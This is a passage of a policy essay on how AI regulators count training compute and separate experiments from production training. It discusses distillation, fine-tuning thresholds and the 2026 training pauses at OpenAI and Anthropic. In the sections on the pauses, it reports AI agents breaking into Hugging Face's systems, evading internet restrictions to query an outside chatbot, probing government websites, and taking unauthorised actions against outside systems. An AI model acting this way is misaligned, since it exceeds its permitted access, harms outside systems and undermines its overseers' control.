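The European Commission bases its enforcement on these non-binding guidelines and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The law firm Orrick, in *EU Commission* (2025), expected the guidelines to change as technology developed, but in May 2026 the Commission's page for them still listed only the July 2025 version.

### Synthetic data

Suppose 2 trillion of the example's 14 trillion training tokens came from the developer's own larger model, which has 5 × 10¹¹ parameters. Generating them took 2 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding the 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used for training gives a total of 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the model crosses the threshold only if the compute used to generate the tokens counts.

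The total also depends on what the developer did with the data. Under the Commission's rules, the same 14 trillion training tokens can lead to quite different results:

| Source of the 2 trillion tokens | FLOP counted for generation | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| People wrote them | 0 | 8.4 × 10²⁴ |
| The larger model generated them, and the developer kept them all | 2 × 10²⁴ | 1.04 × 10²⁵ |
| The larger model generated 10 trillion, and the developer kept the best 2 trillion | 10²⁵ | 1.84 × 10²⁵ |
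| The larger model generated them, and the developer published them | 0 | 8.4 × 10²⁴ |

The last row looks like a loophole. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. That is a good reason for text a developer collects from the internet, but not for text it generated with its own model and then put online.

Erben and colleagues argue against counting reusable synthetic data because an auditor can't easily tell whether a data set contains synthetic text, let alone which model wrote it. The number of rejected samples also varies, so there is no standard amount of compute per token. They worry, too, that counting this data would treat companies that generate it themselves and companies that buy it unequally.

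The first objection is strong for purchased or scraped data but much weaker for data the developer generated itself, because the developer can record the model's size and the number of tokens generated, including rejected ones. The recital also explicitly names synthetic data generation, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge, so the Commission could hardly have ignored it.

Their point about reuse is harder to answer. A developer could use the same 2 trillion tokens to train ten models, and the Commission's approach would add 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to each model's total. That may be acceptable for a threshold that applies to one model at a time, but adding the ten totals to find the company's overall compute would count the token generation ten times.

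Measurement error matters about as much as this dispute. In the example, the synthetic data adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while a 30% margin on the final total is about 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of work that makes up less than 20% of the total, such as the synthetic data here (19%), unless the regulator asks for it.

### Rollouts

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own rollouts. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6, so generation uses more compute than training whenever the developer trains on fewer than a third of the tokens generated.

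Suppose the example model, this time without any synthetic data, generates 6 trillion tokens of rollouts and trains on 1 trillion of them. Generating the rollouts takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the updates take 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The model's total is then 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP if generating the rollouts counts and 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it doesn't.

The Commission's general rule almost certainly covers rollouts, although its annex does not name them. Its treatment of discarded synthetic data suggests that rejected rollouts count as well. The Commission excludes the compute used to train a reward model, which scores the rollouts, but does not mention the compute used to run one.

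Erben and colleagues would also count rollouts, because they depend on the state of the model that produces them. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move by searching through possible continuations, but only about 10¹¹ FLOP to train on that move. Counting only the updates would have left out over 99% of the compute.

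One practical objection is that chip records can't separate rollouts from other jobs on the same chip, but a developer can instead log the tokens each job generates and apply the parameter formula. The more basic problem is a lack of public information. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training took about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons at length before answering, but they say they have little insight into how companies run this kind of training.

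Their distinction between rollouts and synthetic data may also be hard to maintain. A developer can save its highest-scoring rollouts and use them months later to fine-tune another model, when they look like any other reusable data set. The Commission's approach has an advantage here because it counts private data under either label.

### Distillation from another model

Distillation means training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. It can give a small model much of a large model's ability. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher, but running the teacher to produce private training data counts as synthetic data generation.

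If the 5 × 10¹¹-parameter model in the example was trained on 14 trillion tokens, its training took 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but only the 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to run it count toward the student's total.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point out that a developer could use distillation to avoid a threshold by training a teacher model above it, never releasing that model, and selling a student model that falls below. They propose that the law cover any student whose teacher exceeded the threshold. Alternatively, the threshold for distilled models could be ten times lower, because they estimate that distillation and similar methods can cut the compute needed by up to a factor of ten.

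The tenfold figure is rough, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most of the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure compute savings. In one experiment they cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Some of their other examples compare the sizes of the student and teacher models instead of their training compute, and several involve small models from years ago.

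Counting the teacher's compute also creates problems. If a teacher took 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, every student would exceed the EU threshold, even one small enough to run on a phone. A company that distils from a competitor's model over the internet may not know how much compute the competitor used. Pistillo and Villalobos's first proposal seems better suited to a developer's own unreleased teacher, for which the developer has the compute records.

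EU law may already cover some of these teacher models. The Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others. It is unclear whether generating training data for a commercial student model counts as such a process.

### Old weights and merged models

A developer can also start training from the weights of an existing model instead of random numbers. In model expansion, for instance, the developer adds new parameters to a trained model and continues training. The Commission counts the compute used to produce the original weights toward the new model's total. If the original model took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and training after expansion took another 5 × 10²⁴, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

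Pistillo and Villalobos would go further and halve the threshold for expanded models, or cut it to a fifth of its usual level to be cautious. They cite experiments in which expansion saved between 20% and 76% of the compute needed to train a model of the same ability from scratch. But most of these results come from models far smaller than today's, and the size of the saving depends on the exact technique. A regulator that set a separate threshold for each technique would also have to revise them constantly. It seems simpler to count the operations actually performed and lower the threshold for everyone as methods improve.

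Merging combines the weights of several trained models into one. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, trains two specialised versions of it with another 10²⁴ FLOP each, and merges them. Erben and colleagues would count the base once, for a total of 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding up the full training compute of each version would count the base twice and give 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission says to include the compute used to train the combined weights, but does not explain how to treat a shared base. Counting the base once fits that wording better, since the developer trained it only once.

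Erben and colleagues object to simply adding up the compute of merged models, because abilities don't add up in the same way and a rule that penalised merging could discourage a useful technique. For a mixture-of-experts model built from existing models, they would make an exception and count only the compute of the largest one. Ten models that took 10²⁵ FLOP each would then count as 10²⁵ instead of 10²⁶. They admit that a developer could use this exception to hide compute, but see no evidence that anyone does. The exception looks generous, given that the Commission already lets developers argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk.

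### Compute used to run the finished model

The Commission's count, like other training thresholds, leaves out inference by a finished model. Erben and colleagues would also leave it out, because it happens after the developer has finished training. They would count the compute if the developer used the same techniques during training, such as generating many answers and training on the best.

Pistillo and Villalobos would count inference compute beyond the usual amount toward the training total, converted to the amount of training compute that would have the same effect. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per request can match the effect of about 100 times more training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that used 1,000 times the usual compute per request would then count as 10²⁶ FLOP.

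Converting inference compute into training compute would be difficult because the exchange rate varies by task, and in mathematics and coding the gains continue at much higher levels of inference. The same weights could also fall above or below the threshold depending on how long a user lets the model work, which the developer can't know before training. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves note that heavy inference may be too expensive to be an attractive way around a threshold. A separate rule for inference would probably be clearer.

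### Fine-tuning and the one-third rule

The Commission regards a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of a new model, and so responsible for the result, if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for models with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models.

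The test is relative because the same amount of new data takes more compute to process on a larger model. It is only indicative, and the European Commission says that few modifications currently meet it. When one does, the Commission says in its *General FAQ*, the new provider has to document only its own changes. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the heavier duties for such models also apply to the new provider.

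The rule leaves a gap near the threshold. A company that takes the 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP model and trains it for another 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP adds just under a third of the original compute. The modified model has then been trained with 1.11 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, yet neither company appears to have a duty to notify the Commission. If the original developer had done the same extra training, it would have crossed the threshold. The Commission can still designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, but it would first have to know about the model.

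California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have covered models made by fine-tuning an already covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. That fixed amount is 30% of the compute for a model at the 10²⁶ threshold, but only 3% for a model trained with ten times as much compute. Pistillo and Villalobos note that the bill would have missed a model that started below the threshold and crossed it through fine-tuning. SB 53, which became law, covers such a model because it counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications toward the total. It has no equivalent of the one-third rule.

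Pistillo and Villalobos propose a middle option, which is to count fine-tuning towards a threshold only once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one step or several. They made the proposal for Executive Order 14110, which did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. They want to separate ordinary fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of pre-training compute, from a disguised continuation of training. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024, and no regulator could track them all.

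The 15% figure comes from a calculation based on DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which measured how a language model's test loss, its error in predicting text outside its training data, falls with more training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that random variation in the loss is around 1%, so 2% is the smallest fall they can confidently treat as real. In their version of the Chinchilla results, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. A 2% fall therefore requires multiplying compute by 0.98 raised to the power of −1/0.15, or 1.144. They round the extra 14.4% up to 15%.

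This is weak evidence for a rule about fine-tuning. The Chinchilla results describe pre-training, and Pistillo and Villalobos did not test whether fine-tuned models gain new abilities at 15%. Fine-tuning uses selected data and can have a large effect with little compute. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute. Erben and colleagues describe a round of post-training that raised the average test score of Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI, from 58.2 to 61.2. That round took roughly 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/80,000 of the compute used for pre-training.

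A 15% cut-off could still spare regulators from reviewing small modifications, but modifications below it are not necessarily harmless. It would also give developers a new way to stay under a compute threshold. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer could pre-train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and fine-tune it with another 1.3 × 10²⁵, or 14%. The total would be 1.03 × 10²⁶, but only the pre-training compute would count. For the original developer, which has all the records, it is simpler to count every round of fine-tuning, and doing so leaves less room for avoidance.

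## Separating experiments from production training

The European Commission does not count failed experiments toward a model's training compute, however much compute they used. A cap or a pause can exempt experiments altogether, because a government that wants to stop a dangerous model has little reason to stop a doctoral student comparing two training methods. But an exemption gives every developer a reason to describe its production runs as experiments, so the rule needs a test to distinguish the two.

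That test may determine whether most of a large company's research compute is restricted. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. The final training runs of the models it released accounted for only a minority of the $5 billion. The rest includes training for models that OpenAI never released, as well as experiments. The estimates rely largely on press reports of the company's spending. By these estimates, a limit on final runs alone would have left most of the research compute unrestricted.

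### Five possible tests

The simplest test is size. A regulator can treat every run below a certain number of FLOP as an experiment, and a developer knows before starting a run whether it qualifies. MIRI's draft treaty works roughly this way, since runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission, whatever they are for. However, size is only loosely related to purpose. A large company might use 10²⁴ FLOP on an experiment and discard the model, while a start-up uses 10²² FLOP to train a small phone model that it sells.

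A purpose test is closer to what people mean by an experiment, which is a run made to learn something, but it is harder to check. Budgets, launch plans and staff messages give some evidence of why a company started a run, and a law could punish false declarations. But many runs honestly have two purposes, to learn whether a method works and to produce a model that the developer will keep if it does.

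A third option is to separate them by stage of development, with production starting at the main pre-training run. Engineers usually know when that run begins, because they settle the design and assign a large block of chips to it for weeks or months. This test works less well for a company that starts from an existing model and does most of its new work in post-training.

The rule could instead depend on whether the developer keeps the weights. A researcher comparing two methods needs the test scores but may not need the models afterwards. A regulator could exempt any run whose weights the developer deletes within, say, 30 days, since nobody can sell, steal or continue training a model that no longer exists. Proving deletion is difficult because a copy may survive elsewhere. Researchers also have good reasons to keep weights, such as repeating a result or studying how a model works internally.

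Finally, a model could count as production if anyone uses it for something other than measuring it. This is probably the most accurate of the tests, but nobody can apply it until after the run, which is soon enough to require a safety report on release but too late to enforce a ban meant to stop the model from existing.

### How the tests handle hard cases

The tests give different answers when a run changes its role. The table applies each of them to four common situations.

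| Case | Size | Stated purpose | Stage | Weights kept | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer continues training from an experiment's saved weights | Depends on whether both parts count | Experiment, then production | Production from the restart | Production | Production |
| A developer trains a ladder of ever larger test models | Production above the size limit | Experiment | Experiment | Depends on deletion | Experiment |
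| An experiment turns out well and the company releases the model | Experiment, if small | Experiment | Experiment | Production | Production, from release |
| A developer runs reinforcement learning on a finished model | Often experiment, if judged alone | Either | Production | Depends on deletion | Depends on what follows |

In the first case, a ban applies to runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer uses 4 × 10²³ FLOP to test a new mix of data, likes the result, and continues from the saved weights with another 8 × 10²³. Neither part reaches the limit, but the model has received 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. A stage test that starts at the second part misses a third of that training. The Commission's counting rule gives the right total because it includes the first part, which contributed directly to the final model's weights and not only to the researchers' knowledge.

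Ladders of training runs are harder to classify. Before a big run, developers often train a series of models, each several times larger than the last, to check that a method keeps working at scale. If each run uses ten times as much compute as the previous one, five runs from 10²⁰ to 10²⁴ FLOP total 1.11 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only 11% more than the largest run alone. Counting the runs together therefore changes little, and the main question is whether the largest one is an experiment. Its developer can sincerely call it a test for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which might itself be a test for something bigger. A rule based only on the developer's purpose might therefore never identify a production run.

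A fixed ceiling on the size of experiments separates them from production training, and the ceiling may not need to be close to production size. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes predicting the model's final loss from training runs that used at most 1/10,000 of its compute. But loss is easier to predict than particular abilities, so a low ceiling would still deprive developers of useful information about what a larger model could do.

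In the third case, the developer may have truthfully called the run an experiment and ended up with a better model than it expected. This is easy to handle under a disclosure law, because the duties can begin when the developer decides to use the model. It is harder under a cap. If the regulator allows the release, other developers will run experiments in the hope of the same outcome, and if it forbids the release, a useful model goes to waste. It would help to set a condition in advance that a run is exempt only if its weights are never used. To release the model, the developer would then have to apply for approval and train it again, which wastes compute but removes the incentive to mislabel the first run.

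When a developer applies reinforcement learning to a finished model, the experiment and the production run can be the same run. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10²² FLOP to train its current product on a new collection of programming tasks, to find out whether the tasks teach it anything. If they do, the company already has an improved product. The size of a run is a poor guide to whether it is an experiment, because post-training can bring large gains with little compute. One response is the MIRI draft's separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training older models, which applies regardless of what the developer is trying to learn.

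Combining a size limit with a condition on the weights seems to handle these cases best. A run would be exempt if it stayed below a fixed number of FLOP and nobody used the resulting weights except to measure them. If the developer continued training the model or put it to use, all its earlier compute would count. A statement of purpose would still be useful as evidence, since a company's other plans might contradict it. For example, a company might declare that a run was a test of data mixes when its sales staff already had a launch date for the model.

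### The research exemption in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act distinguishes experiments from production training mainly by how the model is later used. Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose AI model, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The exemption applies regardless of the type of training run that produced the model, and it ends when the provider places the model on the market.

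The exemption has no size limit. On the wording alone, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP could qualify for as long as its developer used it only for research. The wording is ambiguous about which research it covers. It clearly includes a prototype that engineers are testing, and it might include a finished model that a company uses to write code for its successor. The Commission's view that some internal uses count as placing a model on the market narrows that second reading.

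The Commission's guidelines also use a test based on stage. They count a model's lifecycle from the start of its large pre-training run, which excludes the smaller experiments that come before.

This works for a developer that runs some small tests and then one very large job, but it is less clear for a ladder of increasingly large runs, because the Commission sets no FLOP figure for "large". A developer that trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP and then a fresh one with 10²⁵ could reasonably treat the first run as an experiment. If it later sold the first model, the exemption would end and that model's life would start with the earlier run. In the resumed-run case, the developer might argue that the model's life began only at the restart, but the compute used before then still counts because it contributed to the model's capabilities.

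A developer must notify the Commission of a model expected to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, but when that duty arises, the model may still be in the research phase that Article 3(63) exempts. The sensible reading is that the duty covers only models the developer intends to market. But a developer could then delay its notice by arguing that it did not yet intend to market the model. To contest that, the Commission would need evidence of the training run's purpose, which would otherwise be unnecessary under a test based on the model's later use.

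### When small runs add up

An exemption for small runs also raises the question of how many a developer may do. The MIRI draft requires approval for runs of 10²² FLOP or more and bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Five hundred runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, each 10% below the approval level, would total 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 4.5 times the level of the ban.

At 40% utilization, 1,000 H100s could complete all 500 runs in 130 days. The developer could also spread the runs over 500 separate clusters of 16 H100s, the largest size that the draft leaves unmonitored, and finish in 16 days. That would take 8,000 chips, but a large company owns many more.

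How much this matters depends on how the runs relate to each other. If they are independent, the developer ends up with 500 small models, none close to what a single run of 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would produce, so the cap on model size has been effective. But the developer has also learned a great deal about which methods work, and may find a better algorithm that produces a more capable model from a run just below the cap.

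If each run instead starts from the weights of the one before, the 500 "experiments" are one large run divided into pieces, and a single model receives all the compute. That model would cross the approval level in the second run, at 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, and the ban level in the 112th. The experiments also form one large run if a developer trains many copies from the same starting weights at once, merges them, and repeats the process.

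The bluntest remedy is to cap the total compute each developer can use in a year on runs too small to need approval. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow 111 of the 500 runs, whether they were independent or chained, and nobody would have to decide which of them were experiments. But even modest equipment uses a lot of compute if it runs continuously. A cluster of 16 H100s performs about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year at 40% use, so a university with five such clusters would use up its whole allowance. Universities also contain many research groups that don't know what the others are running, so the administration would have the new and unwelcome job of rationing compute between them.

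A linked-run rule adds up only runs that contribute to the same model. Two runs would be linked if one started from the other's weights, if the developer merged their results, or if the model from one generated private training data for the other. The rule would add up the runs in the chained and merged versions of the example, but not the independent experiments. It is fairly easy to follow, because software can log which weights each run started from. An inspector with access to two models can often tell whether one descends from the other by comparing their weights. The rule would have to be limited to runs by a single developer and its affiliates. Otherwise, thousands of unrelated researchers who fine-tuned the same published model would all share one total.

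Some drafters may want to go further and link runs that share a purpose, which would put much of ordinary research under the approval system. A student who tries 40 settings of a training method at 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP each uses 2 × 10²² FLOP in total, twice the approval level, without trying to avoid the limit. American banking law has a similar rule for cash. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime to split a deposit to avoid the report. But prosecutors have to show intent, and a person with ordinary business rarely has a reason to make a long series of $9,000 deposits, while a long series of small runs is normal in AI research.

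Another option is a register of experiments. Before each run above a low compute threshold, the developer would record the date, the expected FLOP, the starting weights, the purpose and what it planned to do with the result, but it would not need permission. The regulator could add up the entries and look for patterns, such as 500 runs at 90% of the approval level. Medical researchers register clinical trials before enrolling patients, partly so that they can't redefine the question once they have seen the results. Similarly, an AI developer would have to state the run's purpose before it knew whether the model was any good.

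A large company already has most of this information in the software that assigns jobs to chips. For a small laboratory, the burden depends on the floor. A run of 10²¹ FLOP takes eight H100s less than four days, so a floor at that level could mean a filing every week. Companies would also object on grounds of secrecy, because a list of a company's experiments reveals which ideas it thinks are promising, and competitors and foreign intelligence services would want to read it. The regulator could reduce that risk by collecting only the sizes and starting weights of runs, but then it would not receive the statement of purpose.

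| Remedy | 500 independent runs | 500 chained runs | Burden on ordinary research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly total per developer | Limited | Limited | High for universities with shared chips |
| Linking runs by weights or data | Not limited | Limited | Low, mostly automatic logging |
| Linking runs by purpose | Limited | Limited | High, since series of small runs are routine |
| Register without approval | Visible but not limited | Visible but not limited | Depends on the floor, with a risk to company secrets |

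Linking by weights looks like the best starting point for a treaty that caps the size of models. It blocks the most direct way to evade the cap and places little burden on honest researchers. Adding a register would help most where a few companies hold most of the chips, and a drafter could restrict it to developers with more than 1,000 H100s, for example.

If the aim is to slow research as well, a limit on total research and development compute is more direct, because it counts experiments and production runs equally and regulators don't have to separate them. They would still have to separate research and development from other uses of the company's chips, such as serving customers. Lifland, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), prefers this type of limit to Amodei's proposal to block models that cross a capability threshold without matching safety improvements.

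### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

Companies that paused training in 2026 also had to separate experiments from production training, and they defined the difference in words rather than by FLOP thresholds. Each company wrote its own definition, applied it, and decided when its pause ended.

OpenAI's first pause came after its AI agents broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test in July. On 18 August, the company said it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also kept its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run on hold. That hold ended on 28 August, according to OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026).

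The two restrictions differed in how easily anyone could check them. The "deployment-focused" restriction depended on a run's purpose, so it could cover one reinforcement learning run meant for a product but not another meant for research, even if both used the same model, tasks and chips. It also left out pre-training and smaller experiments. The hold on the frontier run applied to a single job, so an assessor with access to OpenAI's schedule could have confirmed whether that job was running.

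People outside OpenAI had only its statements and what its executives told reporters. In *Will Anthropic slow down?*, Heath (2026) reported on 21 August that the large run was still on hold while OpenAI studied what its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI also said that its expanded monitoring added roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. That suggests the new safeguards used substantial resources, but it doesn't show which training runs had stopped.

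OpenAI's September pause was much broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed the company's internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

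The wording is ambiguous. If "with tool-use" describes only inference, OpenAI stopped all training of its most capable models. If it also describes training and evaluation, ordinary pre-training could have continued, because a model doesn't use tools while it learns to predict text. Press reports took the first reading and described a pause in training the latest models. On either reading, experiments on smaller models could have continued, because the statement covered only the "most capable" models, and OpenAI decided which models those were.

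OpenAI set a condition for ending this pause instead of a date. The Associated Press reported that training would resume once the company was confident it had additional safeguards in place. Reports of the pause don't make clear whether that has happened. A condition makes sense if the purpose is to fix a problem, since nobody knows in advance how long the fix will take. But an outsider who doesn't know what the safeguards are can't tell whether OpenAI has met the condition or resumed training without meeting it.

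### Anthropic's summer pause

Anthropic also restricted some of its training in the summer, after three incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions against outside systems. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests of them. It also paused what it called higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. An environment is a simulated setting, such as a computer with files and a command line, in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores.

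For this pause, Anthropic ranked its environments by how dangerous they seemed and stopped training in the worst ones. Reinforcement learning could continue in the others, and the pause did not cover pre-training. This is a sensible way to target a problem that arose when models acted with access to real systems, but it is nearly impossible to verify from outside because only the company knows the full set of environments and how it ranked them. Anthropic's post about the changes, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), appeared after the pause had begun and gave its length as several weeks.

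Both companies described these pauses as responses to specific failures, and the incidents are enough to explain them. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of an open letter, signed by more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development. The cause affects the scope of the pauses, because a company repairing a fault has a reason to stop the faulty work and continue the rest, whereas slowing the frontier would mean restricting work that is going well.

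### Anthropic's delay of pre-training

Anthropic later postponed pre-training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, which looks more like a restriction of that second kind. Amodei said no incident prompted it. The delay applies a stage test to one model, and smaller-scale research continues, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) also reports.

Reports of the delay often made it sound broader than it was. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* described a pause in training, but the share prospectus behind that story referred to a delay in pre-training. Anthropic filed the prospectus on 26 October, before the month in which the run was due to start. The company postponed the start date and did not stop any run partway through. Postponing a run is cheaper than interrupting one that already occupies thousands of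 chips.

Anthropic announced other restrictions at about the same time, separate from the delay, and none of them limits experiments. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company had postponed full internal deployment of one frontier model and had recently paused general releases of new ones. Anthropic also adopted its 14-day wait before using new frontier models for capability research.

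Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic assesses the safety of significant algorithmic advances, and how easily people can monitor the resulting models, before it uses those advances in training. Researchers can therefore find a better method during the delay, but the method has to pass a review before it enters a production run. A regulator could similarly review the results that a developer wanted to carry over into a large run, instead of classifying every experiment. The weakness in Anthropic's case is that the company both carries out the review and decides which advances are significant.

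People disagree about how much the delay slows Anthropic down. In the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI, Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates from his modelling that a six-week delay in pre-training, with research continuing, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

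The two claims are compatible because Anthropic could lose six weeks of its lead on a single model without much changing when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland's figure comes from a model of future AI progress and is very uncertain, so the exact number of days deserves little weight. But a small delay is plausible if experiments use most of the compute and produce much of the progress, since a company that delays one production run and keeps experimenting slows only part of the work that improves its models.

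### What outsiders could tell about the delay

Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. The same problem applies to the end of the delay, because Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough to begin. The newsletter also points out that Anthropic kept releasing new products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The releases are consistent with the announcement because those models had already been through pre-training, but they show why customers could not have noticed the delay.

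Even the announced length of the delay is vague. "At least six weeks, from November to January" could mean a delay of exactly six weeks, from 20 November to 1 January, or one of at least two months, from 1 November to some date in January. A reader can't tell which is closer to the plan.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pre-training one group of models and would now spend the time and compute on post-training them, as it might have done anyway. The announcement would then be accurate, but the restriction would change almost nothing. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably speak out if such a public claim were false. That offers some protection against an outright lie, but much less against a flattering description of the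 normal schedule, because an employee might see nothing to report.

The prospectus is the best public evidence that the delay involved a real decision, because a false statement in it would carry legal risk. Anthropic also disclosed the delay there before November, so it did not invent the delay afterwards to explain a late start. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) adds that the company warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue growth.

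The prospectus leaves unclear how far the delay was a safety measure intended to slow development. NDTV and EconoTimes both report that the filing explained the delay as protection against theft. Amodei's essay, five weeks later, also gave alignment as a reason and presented the delay as part of pacing the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not pace the frontier on its own, apart from accepting embedded evaluators. Perhaps the company's thinking changed between October and November, or perhaps it described the same decision differently to suit each audience. The reason matters because it determines what has to improve before training can start. Better protection of the weights would address the reason given to investors, but only some of the reasons given in the essay.

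A register would have settled some of this easily. If Anthropic had filed its planned start date and the expected size of the run with a regulator in the summer, the regulator could have confirmed the original plan and recorded the actual start. An embedded evaluator could do much the same from inside the company. Ruling out a comparable run elsewhere in the company under another name would still be harder. Anthropic now trains its most sensitive models on highly restricted clusters, so those are the obvious place for an assessor to start.

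## Separating research from deployment, and safety work from capability work

Anthropic delayed one pre-training run, but its finished models could still help with the research that continued. A rule that takes effect when a model goes on sale does not restrict the model's use in research before then.

### Why release comes too late

Regulating at release made sense while AI models were of little use to their developers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how that changed inside the company. Until 2023, its staff wrote their own code and documents. They then began copying short pieces of code from chatbots, and since 2025 they have used agents that write and edit whole files.

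METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on a partisan news site, adds that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. The article also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can do little to check the estimate.

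Some researchers expect far larger effects. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes the reasoning of Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought. He thinks fewer than a hundred people may drive the biggest innovations in AI. If a company's model could match them, the company could run thousands or millions of copies. Each generation of AI could then help design the next, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. Amodei says today's models can't build their successors without people, but may be able to soon.

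Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March, starts using it to develop its successor the next day, and releases it on 1 June. A rule that takes effect at release would apply three months late, and if the company never released the model, the rule would never apply. Such a rule also gives the company a reason to keep its strongest models in-house.

Legislators have begun to cover internal deployment. California's SB 53 does so through the risk summaries it requires. Fist and colleagues describe a broader federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026. The bill would require developers to publish how they review risk assessments before deciding to deploy a model internally, and to send the Department of Commerce confidential reports on the risks of internal use. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and note whether they involved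 internal use.

Amodei's proposals for legislation, published on 30 November 2026, would go beyond disclosure and let the authorities stop companies from using a frontier model internally if that use posed an unacceptable risk, Mynavi News reports. Companies would have to assess the risks when they began training a new frontier model and again when they began using it internally.

Internal deployment includes both an accountant asking the new model to check a spreadsheet and an engineer asking it to redesign the training code, but only the engineer is helping to build a successor. Drafters who want to slow work on successors without stopping other internal uses have proposed waiting periods, fixed shares of a company's compute, and bans on named kinds of research.

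### Waiting periods

A waiting period bars a company from using a new model for research on later models until some time after its training ends. Proposed waiting periods differ greatly in length and somewhat in scope.

| | Anthropic's own commitment | Amodei's proposal for law | AI Futures Project's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 days | 60 to 90 days | About nine months |
| Models covered | Those that advance the frontier | Frontier models with greatly improved abilities | All models |
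| Work covered | Research to improve later models' capabilities | Research to improve later models' capabilities | All AI research and development, perhaps with exemptions |
| Who can change the length | Anthropic | A government agency could extend it | The government |
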